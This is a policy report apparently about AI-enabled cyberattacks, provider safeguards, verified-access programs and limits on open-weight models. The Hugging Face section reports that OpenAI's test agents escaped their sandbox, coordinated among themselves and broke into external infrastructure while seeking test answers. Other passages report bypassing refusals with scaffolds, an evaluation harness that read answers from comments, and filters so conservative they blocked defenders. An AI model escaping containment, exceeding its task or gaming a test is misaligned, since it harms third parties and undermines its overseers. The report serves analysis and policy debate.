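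### Power, water and hospitals

Finance relies on the same digital foundations as energy, telecommunications and public services, so an attack could spread from one sector to another, according to an IMF blog post republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic business chamber.

Observed AI-assisted attacks on the machinery itself are much harder to find. CERT-In's threat-hunting found agents operating in businesses, government and universities. These could include a utility's offices, but CERT-In does not describe anyone taking control of a plant. The best evidence that AI can do this still comes from simulations such as Cooling Tower, which Mythos Preview completed.

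An intruder in a real plant needs to know what its equipment does. A control program at a waterworks may show that valve 14 is open without showing whether it feeds a chemical tank or a drain. Another waterworks may have wired the same equipment differently. The intruder also has to deal with alarms, mechanical safety devices and staff who can work the controls by hand. The attackers who cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015 had spent months inside the power companies' networks. Crews restored power within hours by switching equipment manually.

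AI could shorten those months of study if the plant's manuals and diagrams are on its office computers, since an agent can read thousands of pages overnight. But the agent can't easily learn about changes missing from the diagrams, such as a moved pipe. It also has no safe way to practise, unlike an agent that can test its attack on a copy of a blockchain.

Some attacks on infrastructure don't require this knowledge. In 2021, criminals attacked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel along the US East Coast. The company itself shut the pipeline down as a precaution, and filling stations ran out of petrol. Attacking office networks is the more realistic route for a lone attacker, because they are much the same everywhere and current agents can already break into them.

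Hospitals are similarly exposed because doctors can't work normally without patient records, test results and appointment lists, which are stored on ordinary computers. In 2017, the WannaCry malware disrupted about a third of England's health service trusts, even though nobody had targeted a particular hospital. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many of the computers didn't have it.

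Some equipment can't be patched. A pump controller or a scanner may last for decades, long after its manufacturer has stopped updating the software or gone out of business. Where a fix exists, installing it may mean shutting down a turbine or getting a medical device's manufacturer to approve the change. The operator can still put the old machine on a separate network and restrict what may connect to it, but a forgotten exception for remote maintenance can leave the machine exposed.

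Such equipment used to have some protection because few attackers had learned the old programming languages it runs on. Adrian and colleagues warn that advanced models can find and exploit flaws in this specialised code. They also list AI's limited effectiveness against custom-built systems as an advantage for defenders. Both can be true, because a model may process an obscure language well but lack information about one plant's private software. The equipment most at risk is therefore old, common and well documented.

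### Weaknesses in cryptography

Banks, power companies and blockchains all rely on *cryptography*, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. In late 2026, AI models found weaknesses in some cryptographic methods. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

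That assessment comes from the companies whose models made the discoveries, and the restrictions make it hard for outsiders to check. Keeping the details private is still reasonable while the people responsible for the affected systems work out what to do, because publishing a weakness would also reveal it to lone attackers.

A payment system uses cryptography in two main ways. Encryption hides card numbers and account details from anyone who intercepts them. A *digital signature* lets a bank check that an instruction came from someone who holds a particular secret key and that nobody altered it on the way. A person who could forge signatures wouldn't need to steal a password or deceive an employee, because the false instruction would pass the bank's check.

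If a thief had a practical way to forge digital signatures, a bank would still have payment limits, reconciliation and some chance of reversing the payment, and these defences would make a large difference by slowing the theft. On a blockchain, a valid signature is usually all it takes to move coins, so the thief would have the same power as if they had stolen everyone's keys.

Replacing a weak cryptographic method also takes longer than fixing an ordinary bug. Developers have to agree on a new method before every bank, card terminal and supplier that exchanges messages can adopt it, and old equipment that can't be updated has to be replaced. A weakness can therefore be urgent for the people who run these systems even if attackers won't be able to exploit it for years.

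## Safeguards and restricted access on hosted models

The companies that restricted those findings in cryptography also limit what customers can do with their models. A provider can train a model to refuse some requests, screen requests with a separate program, close accounts, check who its users are, and withhold a model from the public. It can do most of this only while the model stays on its own servers.

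### What each measure can stop

A model gives a *trained refusal* when it declines a request it recognises as harmful, as it learned to do in training. Trained refusals work best against people who say plainly what they want, and less well when someone asks for a small piece of a larger attack, because the piece may look like ordinary programming.

A *classifier* is a separate program that screens requests or answers and blocks those that look dangerous. The provider can update it without retraining the model. Cycode, a security company with approved access to Claude, describes two kinds of activity that Anthropic blocks. Ransomware development and mass data theft have almost no legitimate use, so Anthropic blocks them for everyone. Other work, such as exploiting a flaw to test a defence, is *dual-use*, meaning that both attackers and defenders need it. Anthropic blocks this work by default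 but can lift the block for approved users.

According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, ordinary customers can still use Claude to look for flaws in their own source code, but classifiers may interrupt them if they analyse malware or check that an exploit works. A provider can't easily tell whose code a customer has submitted, especially with smart contracts, whose code is usually public.

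If attackers are rare, even a very accurate classifier will block more innocent people than attackers. Suppose a million people use a model for security work and 100 of them are attackers. A classifier that catches 99% of the attackers and wrongly blocks 1% of everyone else would stop 99 attackers and about 10,000 defenders. These figures are invented, but they show why a provider can't simply make its filters stricter.

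Account monitoring has an advantage over screening single requests, because a long attack gives the provider many chances to notice. If each request had a one-in-1,000 chance of giving the attacker away, the chance of detection over 1,000 requests would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Related requests tend to look alike, so the chances of detecting each one aren't independent. Detection may also come after the break-in, and a banned user can try to open another account. Identity checks make opening another account harder and deter people who need to stay anonymous.

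In a *staged release*, a developer gives a new model to selected organisations before releasing it to the public. This prevents even a lone attacker who is good at getting past filters from using the model, as long as nobody with access leaks or abuses it. The protection lasts until somebody releases a comparable model.

### How often a model refused

A test on smart contracts shows how uneven refusals can be. In *Beyond Detection*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to write exploits for 104 practice contracts with known flaws. The model received each contract and a description of its flaw, but could not test or correct its exploit. It refused in 53 cases (51%) and wrote a working exploit in 35, or 69% of the cases it didn't refuse.

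Refusals depended heavily on the type of flaw. GPT-5.1 refused 23 of the 31 cases of *reentrancy*, in which an attacker calls back into a contract before it has updated its records, but only one of the 15 cases of faulty arithmetic. This may be because reentrancy is a notorious way to steal, while an arithmetic error looks like any other bug. An attacker who doesn't care which contract to rob could look for the flaws that the model rarely refuses, so refusals would hinder them much less than the 51% average refusal rate suggests.

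The researchers then put GPT-5.1 inside their own scaffold, KASS, which looks up similar flaws in past audit reports, plans an attack, writes the exploit, and tests and repairs it. With KASS, GPT-5.1 succeeded on 98 of the 104 contracts. It failed on only six, so it must have exploited at least 47 of the 53 it had first refused.

KASS also presents the task to the model differently, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that change from the effect of the technical help. The help clearly mattered, because success fell to 22% when the researchers removed the step that repairs faulty code. The contracts were short, averaging 44 to 130 lines depending on the type of flaw, and GPT-5.1 is now an old model. The test is good evidence that a model that refuses a plain request can still be made to do the task, but it can't show how well the newest filters work.

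Measurements of safeguards can also make them look weaker than they are. Riegler and colleagues had a group of small models make 225 attempts to get harmful answers from each of two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. An AI grader judged that 40% of the attempts on Claude had succeeded. When a researcher read those answers, none contained usable harmful instructions, and many were refusals that the grader had counted as successes. The same check lowered GPT-4o's rate only from 61% to 46%. Just one person did this check, and other automated graders put Claude's rate between 2% and 12%, but every grader found a lower rate for Claude than for GPT-4o.

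### Prevention or displacement

A refused attacker can give up or switch to another model. Let s₁ be the chance of success with the hosted model, s₂ the chance with the best substitute, and d the share of refused attackers who switch. The average number of successful attacks prevented per refused attacker is then

s₁ − d × s₂

On the practice contracts, GPT-5.1 has a success rate (s₁) of 0.94 in KASS, and DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, has a success rate (s₂) of 0.85 in the same scaffold. Blocking 100 attackers from GPT-5.1 would therefore prevent only about 10 successes if they all switched to DeepSeek-V3.2, or about 52 if half switched and half gave up.

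In the summer of 2026, the best hosted models could take over Chrome's V8 engine through about half of the flaws in ExploitBench, while Kimi K3 did not succeed with any. Blocking attackers from the hosted models would therefore have prevented nearly all of these browser exploits, even if every attacker had switched to Kimi K3. On AISI's newer simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, so blocking access would prevent very few successful attacks unless attackers gave up instead of switching models.

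Nobody has measured how often people switch to another model after a refusal. The operator of the Hermes agent turned to a less restricted DeepSeek model after OpenAI refused requests, and the agent then failed to break into anything, but this is only one person in one session. A novice who gets a refusal seems more likely to give up than someone who has spent months on an attack. Safeguards on hosted models should therefore reduce casual misuse more than determined misuse, and they help most when the available substitutes are much worse.

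### From fifty organisations to individual applicants

Anthropic's largest staged release, *Project Glasswing* (2026), began on April 7, 2026. It gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic set no end date and had no plans to release Mythos Preview to the public.

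In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries were joining the project, including power, water and healthcare providers. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

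Choosing partners this way protects widely used software first. It does little directly for a small water company or a DeFi service with two developers, although they benefit when a partner fixes software they use. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need such models.

On October 6, Anthropic opened its strongest models to many more defenders through the Cyber Verification Program. The earlier version had one level of access to Anthropic's less restricted models. The new one has three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes as follows.

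| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Limit on users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | None by default for organisations; one for individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
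| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and transfers between banks | 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Glasswing members move to Specialized Access and keep their terms for the models they already use. Every tier includes the Mythos models, so an individual researcher can now apply for a kind of model that only about 50 organisations could use in April.

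Individuals have to show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic normally keeps records of how members use the models to look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. Approval has no fixed term, but Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it at any time. Extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage remain forbidden in every tier.

The rules are fairly well suited to keeping out lone attackers. Someone working alone can't apply for help with developing exploits. A small testing firm without an established credential needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. A patient criminal could fake some of this or take over an approved person's account, which is presumably why Anthropic also requires strong login security. But Defense Access is hard to separate from exploit development, because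 proving a flaw is real often means showing how someone could use it.

These rules also keep out honest researchers who work alone and need to write exploits. Access also depends on geography, because Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access.

OpenAI chose to admit more people sooner. It launched its equivalent scheme in February (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026) and in April began expanding it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams (Tarre, *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*, 2026). People in the highest tier could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions on security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's expansion with the roughly 40 organisations then getting access to Mythos Preview.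 In May, OpenAI announced a limited preview of a newer model, GPT-5.5-Cyber (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026).

Admitting thousands of people gives small defenders a better chance of finding flaws before attackers do, but it also makes it more likely that a dishonest applicant will be approved. The two companies' models differed in ability, so their policies may not have been equally risky. No published figures compare how often approved users misused their access under the two schemes.

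### When a provider holds a model back

The benefit of holding a model back depends on what rival developers release. On April 30, about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI published results for the publicly available GPT-5.5. Riegler and colleagues point out that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level cyber tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview kept a large lead in browser exploits for longer, so restricting it protected browsers more than it protected targets that attackers could reach with ordinary hacking skills. GPT-5.5 also had its own safeguards, so public access didn't give attackers all the capabilities AISI had measured.

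A week after expanding Glasswing, Anthropic had a new public model, Fable 5, with filters that redirected some security requests. Dianne Penn, a product manager at the company, said the filters were deliberately conservative and would also catch some legitimate work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

Governments can withdraw access too. That same month, a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched off both models for all customers to comply. It understood that the order came after someone had found a way past the models' safeguards, but said the flaws found that way were simple and that other public models could find them unaided. Riegler and colleagues report that the government lifted the order on June 30, after CAISI had tested the safeguards and called them "extraordinarily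 strong". Defenders who relied on the models lost access for about three weeks.

On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the aim is to let safety measures keep up with development. The company also delayed its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be extended if progress on safety and security wasn't satisfactory by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

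Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of someone using a model for a cyberattack depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. That is true of each model, but a lone attacker needs only one suitable model from any developer. Although the pause keeps Anthropic's next advance out of public hands, it does not affect models that are already public, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download.

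Anthropic had acknowledged in June that safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level cyber abilities did not yet exist at Anthropic or, as far as it knew, anywhere else. Filters also had to be precise enough to let defenders work, and during an attack in July, imprecise filters got in their way.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, an AI agent system broke into part of its infrastructure through the software that processes datasets. The agents stole passwords and other credentials, then moved through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's AI-assisted monitoring alerted it to the break-in.

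Hugging Face's security team needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the intruder had done. It first sent the logs to hosted frontier models, which Fortune (2026) later identified as Anthropic's. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and exploits. The team then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the stolen credentials in the logs left the company.

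Hugging Face did not know at the time that OpenAI's own agents were behind the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking ExploitGym, the exploit test described earlier, with weaker safeguards than customers' models have. They were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but they found a way out, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and, with no person directing the attack, broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. An unreleased research model did most of this, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

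Outside researchers support this account. Two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes the multi-day hack to OpenAI's agents.

The incident is therefore not an example of a lone attacker, but it is good evidence of how safeguards can hinder defenders, because the filters would have blocked the same logs whoever had caused the attack. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, called it the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms people's ability to secure software. The measured harm was small, though. Hugging Face had the staff and machines to run a large model itself, and still finished its analysis faster than it could have by hand. A small business might have had neither the staff nor the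 machines to do this during a break-in.

Safeguards can also interfere with research on safeguards. When Riegler and colleagues used an Anthropic model as one of their graders, its filter blocked it from scoring 51 of the 450 answers they were studying.

Defense Access now covers the kind of analysis that Hugging Face needed. But even a two-day review would last for most of a weekend attack, so a company has to apply before it needs help. Hugging Face recommends that defenders have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines, and says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The open-weight model it used to avoid those safeguards would also let an attacker avoid them.

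OpenAI's investigation also found evidence in favour of safeguards. In later tests, the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI concluded that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. These results are about models that went beyond their task, so they don't show that the same measures would work as well against a customer who wants to attack somebody.

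### How much of the ability lies in the scaffold

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, by Riegler and colleagues, raises a different objection, arguing that hacking ability belongs to the whole system of model, scaffold and instructions, so a policy that controls only the model misses much of it. Its main evidence is the experiment, described earlier, in which a tiny model needed a full scaffold to find nine planted flaws. Handmade attacks and simple pattern searches found seven of the nine, and the only find credited to the model duplicated one from another part of the system.

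Riegler and colleagues accept that this scaffold's perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform on other software. They had adjusted the scaffold through five versions against the same nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines. They base their argument on the difference between the results with and without the handmade parts. They also cite tests in which the same model scored from 20% to 80% on a set of 89 computing tasks, depending on the scaffold.

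The KASS results are stronger evidence for the same point because they come from a larger test. DeepSeek-V3.2 exploited 20% of the 104 contracts in Claude Code, a general coding scaffold, and 85% in KASS. With KASS, it did far better than GPT-5.1 when GPT-5.1 was asked directly, even excluding GPT-5.1's refusals. Denying someone access to GPT-5.1 would probably do little to stop them from exploiting simple contracts if they still had DeepSeek and a good scaffold.

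One reply is that building a good scaffold takes expertise. The researchers spent months on theirs and had to understand types of flaws, testing tools and how evaluations can go wrong. One early version appeared to find every flaw because it was reading the answers in the program's comments. Most lone attackers couldn't build a good scaffold, so taking away the strongest model would leave them with little.

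Riegler and colleagues answer that policy mainly targets states, organised criminals and other persistent groups, who can build scaffolds, and that anyone can use a scaffold once somebody publishes it. The first point doesn't apply to lone attackers, because the need for expertise is a real barrier for them, as Riegler and colleagues accept for the typical attacker. Published scaffolds are the more serious problem, since lone attackers can use them too. The Cairn operator attacked over 1,000 websites with a free scaffold and fewer than 100 characters of instructions.

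Cairn still needed capable models, apparently including Claude Code, so safeguards on the model can still help after a scaffold is published. An attacker with the scaffold no longer needs expertise in directing the attack, but does need access to a good enough model. For browser exploits, that was still a large obstacle in May, when Cheng and colleagues reported that only one model besides Mythos Preview had taken full control of V8. That model did so through two flaws, compared with Mythos Preview's 21, and only with a proprietary scaffold. For simple contracts, a free scaffold and an open-weight model may already be enough.

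Riegler and colleagues would keep restrictions and also require whoever builds a scaffold to assess what the whole system can do, though they acknowledge that attackers would ignore this duty. A scale that Anthropic proposed after the June suspension may be more practical for providers. It rates methods of bypassing safeguards from 0 to 4, based partly on how much ability they add. A method scores 0 if a public tool could achieve the same result in an equivalent scaffold without extra expert help. The same method would therefore score lower as open-weight models improved, even if the hosted model's filters had not changed.

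## Arguments over limiting open-weight releases

Safeguards on hosted models protect less as open-weight models catch up, so some policymakers want to control which models developers may publish. The dispute intensified in Washington in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and reports emerged that US officials might bar American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. In response, more than 200 companies and other organisations, but not Anthropic, signed Microsoft's open letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

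### The case for limits

The case for limiting open-weight releases starts with the fact that nobody can recall published weights, even if the developer later discovers a dangerous ability. Microsoft and the other signatories concede this and add that modified versions are hard to trace.

Users can also remove or bypass the safeguards. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* that people can do this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, or by wording requests so that it doesn't refuse. A novice may not know how to fine-tune a model, but somebody more skilled can do it once and share the result. There was little to remove from Kimi K3.1 Pro, since it refused none of the hacking tasks that British testers gave it.

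A third premise is that lone attackers depend on public releases because they have few other ways to get a model. This is the weakest part of the case, since the Cairn operator apparently used Claude Code alongside DeepSeek, and CyberCartel used Claude and Grok. In *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026), Jessica Ji of Georgetown University says that open models of similar ability may be harder to set up but cost attackers less. The premise holds best for abilities that hosted providers manage to block, such as writing browser exploits.

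Finally, delaying a release gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tools, though this helps only organisations that use the time.

In a July post setting out Anthropic's position, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his main worry is authoritarian governments building the most powerful models, whether or not they publish them. His second worry is misuse, including cyberattacks, and he accepts that open weights may be riskier than closed ones in this respect. But he opposes a ban and says Anthropic has never asked for one. He argues that barring legitimate American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop criminals, who are unlikely to be among those businesses. He would instead keep advanced chips from China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

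Amodei does not say what should happen to an open model that fails mandatory testing. If failure blocked its release, the testing requirement would amount to a ban on that model, but if failure had no consequences, lone attackers could still download it.

Amodei's best example of attackers gaining more than defenders comes from biology, where someone might make a virus quickly and a vaccine could take years to reach everyone. The case is less clear for software, because a developer can use the same model as the attacker and sometimes fix a flaw within days, although old equipment and slow updates can delay the fix for years. Amodei thinks testing should settle which side gains more.

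Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells access to closed models, which compete with cheap open ones. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes the company as the only frontier lab that declined to sign the letter, while it was heading for a stock market listing. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

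The letter's supporters also have interests at stake. The chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips people use to run open models, led the campaign for it. OpenAI signed too, two days after Axios reported that the company was warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

### The case against limits

Defenders sometimes need a model they can run themselves. Microsoft and the other signatories, including the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, argue that defenders need abilities comparable to the attackers'. The best evidence for this is the attack on Hugging Face, whose staff turned to an open-weight model after hosted ones refused to help. Mishcon de Reya (2026), a law firm, adds that open models are important for analysing sensitive data and for authorised security tests.

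These examples show that defenders need some capable model on their own machines, but not that every new model has to be public. Commey suggests that operators of critical infrastructure could keep a private, vetted model, or hosted providers could offer identified responders an emergency mode with extra logging. Either option would take preparation, and a small company might not qualify.

Another objection is that other countries will release models anyway. A commentary in Just Security argues that ending open-weight development in the United States would steer the world towards Chinese models without slowing Chinese progress. Woodward and Rogoyski recall the American attempt to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s. The methods spread through research papers and free software, and the government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000.

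The comparison with encryption is imperfect because a good programmer could write an encryption program alone, while training a model like Kimi K3 takes thousands of scarce chips. Limits on open weights could therefore last longer than limits on encryption if the few companies able to train such models all followed them. Because the strongest open-weight models come from China, an American limit alone would achieve little.

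Critics also point out that capable attackers can get advanced abilities elsewhere, and Mishcon de Reya thinks restrictions won't stop sophisticated groups from doing so. That is probably right, but it isn't an objection to limits aimed at lone attackers, who have fewer sources, unless those limits also keep the model from defenders. Defenders would then have weaker tools than the states and gangs they face.

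The last objection is that limits would leave power over the best models with a few companies, so a break-in, business decision or government order at one of them could affect everybody. The American order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June is one example. The French president warned afterwards that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

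A commentary in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open-weight releases a terrible idea but argues that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

### A model of who has to wait

Much of this dispute is about who would have to wait for a dangerous ability, and for how long. Commey turns that into a mathematical model in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. A laboratory has already built a model that both attackers and defenders could use, and a planner who cares about everyone's welfare compares four policies:

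- controlled access, in which the model stays on the provider's servers or goes only to approved users
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model early and everyone gets it later
- immediate open weights with safeguards that users can remove
- immediate open weights with few restrictions.

The planner considers three groups. *Sophisticated adversaries*, such as states and organised criminals, look for a substitute if they can't get the model. *Opportunistic attackers* use whatever is easy to get. Most lone attackers belong to this group, although a skilled one may not. *Distributed defenders* are the many companies, public bodies and volunteer programmers who protect software.

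In Commey's model, adversaries under controlled access find an adequate substitute at an average rate λ_S, and defenders at a rate λ_D. With the illustrative starting values, the average wait (1/λ) is about 1.05 years for adversaries and about 1.43 years for defenders.

The main condition is whether λ_S is greater than λ_D. If it is, withholding gives sophisticated adversaries more time with the ability than defenders get. At any later time t, an immediate release would have added

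qᵢ × e^(−λᵢt)

to the expected ability of group i. Here q is how useful the model is to the group, and the second factor is the chance that the group would still lack a substitute. After one year, with the starting rates and q set to 1 for everyone, release adds about 0.39 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.50 for defenders. For opportunistic attackers, whose rate is close to zero, it adds almost the full 1.

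Defenders can thus gain more than sophisticated adversaries from a release while lone attackers gain most of all. To judge the release, the planner also has to know how much harm or protection each group produces with the ability. Over a fixed period, release is better on security grounds if

φ_D × ΔC_D > φ_S × ΔC_S + φ_O × ΔC_O + I

where ΔC is the ability that release adds for a group, φ is the harm or protection that the group gets out of each unit of ability, and I is the cost of being unable to recall the weights. The letters D, S and O stand for defenders, sophisticated adversaries and opportunistic attackers.

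The full calculation adds up benefits b and harm H over time, counts later years for less, and subtracts the cost of irreversibility:

W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

where W is welfare and ρ is the rate at which the future is discounted. Harm depends partly on the gap between adversaries' and defenders' abilities. A wide gap does disproportionately more damage than a narrow one, and the gap shrinks when more maintainers, with knowledge of different software, take part in the defence. Opportunistic misuse is added on top.

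In a simplified version of the model, there can be a threshold for λ_S, the rate at which adversaries find substitutes. Controlled access is better below the threshold, and release is better above it. But if opportunistic misuse is severe enough, controlled access is better however quickly adversaries find substitutes.

A defender-first window helps only if defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at an average rate μ and the window lasts for a time τ, the chance of this is

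μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

In Commey's example, defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months. A one-year window then works about 11% of the time, and even a window that never closed would work only one time in nine. If both sides were equally fast, a window could work at most half the time. Speeding up repairs may therefore do more good than lengthening the window.

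With Commey's starting values, the best policy is a window of 1.72 years, slightly ahead of open weights with safeguards and well ahead of permanent control. Across 2,048 combinations of values, safeguarded open weights come first in 43.6%, the window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. Commey chose the ranges for these values and did not estimate them from data, so the percentages are not probabilities that each policy is right. Controlled access comes first in 32.3% of combinations with wider ranges and 7.7% with narrower ones.

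The result depends heavily on the amount of opportunistic misuse. Controlled access wins in only 2.5% of the combinations in the lowest quarter of the misuse range but in 38.2% of those in the highest quarter. Nobody has measured the actual level of misuse, which is probably the most important missing number for lone attackers.

The model also seems to overstate how long one laboratory can protect people from lone attackers. Its starting case assumes that opportunistic misuse under controlled access stays at 4% of its level under minimally restricted release for as long as control lasts. With a release lag of several months, however, lone attackers will soon be able to download a comparable AI model from somebody else. The assumption would be more realistic if every leading developer withheld such models.

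### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that each month of access to a new model lets lone attackers do $2 million of damage and capable groups do $3 million, while letting defenders prevent $4 million. If withholding delays these three groups by L, S and D months, it saves, in millions of dollars,

2L + 3S − 4D

All the figures here are invented, and the sum leaves out discounting and benefits unrelated to security.

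| | Each month of access | Delay with no close rival | Delay when a rival is about to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone attackers | $2 million of damage | 12 months | 2 months |
| Capable groups | $3 million of damage | 4 months | None |
| Defenders | $4 million of damage prevented | 2 months | 6 months |
| Result of withholding | | $28 million saved | $20 million lost |

Withholding a model helps when the developer has no close rival, because lone attackers have to wait a year while the developer approves most defenders within two months. If a rival is about to publish, withholding an equally dangerous model does harm. Capable groups already have a substitute, and lone attackers download the rival's model two months later. Defenders take longer than that because a bank or hospital may need legal and security approval before it runs a foreign model.

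The second result would change if the developer gave defenders access in less than a month. Withholding the model would then save money again, although not much. A developer that withholds a model can therefore do a lot of good by approving defenders quickly, and it has more control over that than over a rival's release date.

### Which attackers developers plan for

To use Commey's model, a developer has to know which people a release would help. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, offers a way to describe them before anyone has attacked. It rates an attacker on six attributes:

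- *technical sophistication*, from typing requests into a chatbot to changing a model's weights and beyond
- *prior domain knowledge*, such as existing skill in hacking
- *organisational capacity*, from one person or a cluster of up to four to an institution of 100 or more
- *operational infrastructure*, the equipment and systems the attacker already has
- *financial capacity*, from under $1,000 to over $10 million
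- *time horizon*, from under a day to more than six months.

RAND's scale combines staff, money and time into one grade. Zhang rates them separately, so that a skilled person with little money doesn't get the same grade as a beginner with a lot. If one person ran the Cairn campaign, they would get the lowest rating for organisation, but the second of five for money (about $5,000) and the third of five for time (about three weeks).

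Developers can then use the ratings to decide how to run a test. Someone with a day and $500 can't pay for as many attempts as a group with a month and $50,000, so a success rate over 100 tries is a better measure of the threat from the group than from the individual. Developers should also use expert test subjects when the attacker is an expert, and test a version of the model without its safeguards when the attacker is able to retrain it.

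There are 12,500 possible combinations of ratings, far too many to test, so a developer still has to choose a few. Zhang built the levels from existing research on terrorism, weapons and cybercrime, and offers two invented profiles as examples. It would take an experiment to find out whether different testers would rate the same attacker alike.

Current safety policies are often vague about attackers. Zhang surveyed the policies of twelve frontier developers in April 2026 and found that five, including Anthropic's and Nvidia's, did not describe who might misuse a model for hacking. Amazon's policy refers to "a moderately skilled actor" with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. Magic, a coding company, considers a talented computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing. Google DeepMind's policy mentions well-resourced state actors.

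A model could be safe by one of these standards and unsafe by another. A developer that considers only how much its model helps states may judge the added danger small, because states already have experts, and miss how much the model helps a novice. Zhang also found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly not published such descriptions, although their releases can't be undone.

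### Current rules

A June 2026 executive order set up government testing of AI models before release. Under the resulting framework, the government asks makers of closed American models to submit them voluntarily if the models have state-of-the-art hacking abilities, but exempts American open-weight models, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). The closest federal check therefore applies to models that their providers can still withdraw after release. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

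An earlier rule had a similar gap. In January 2025, the Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but only if the models were closed. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before its main requirements took effect. States also have rules, such as California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage serious risks.

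A stricter American law might also be challenged in court. Vagle (2026) explains in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether the US constitution protects weights as speech, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme.

The European Union's AI Act does not require a licence to publish weights. It exempts many open models from some documentation duties, but not those it classes as posing *systemic risk*. Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to belong to this class. Developers of systemic-risk models have to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether the weights are open or not. The European Commission can fine a developer or order a model off the EU market, but it can't remove copies from people's computers.

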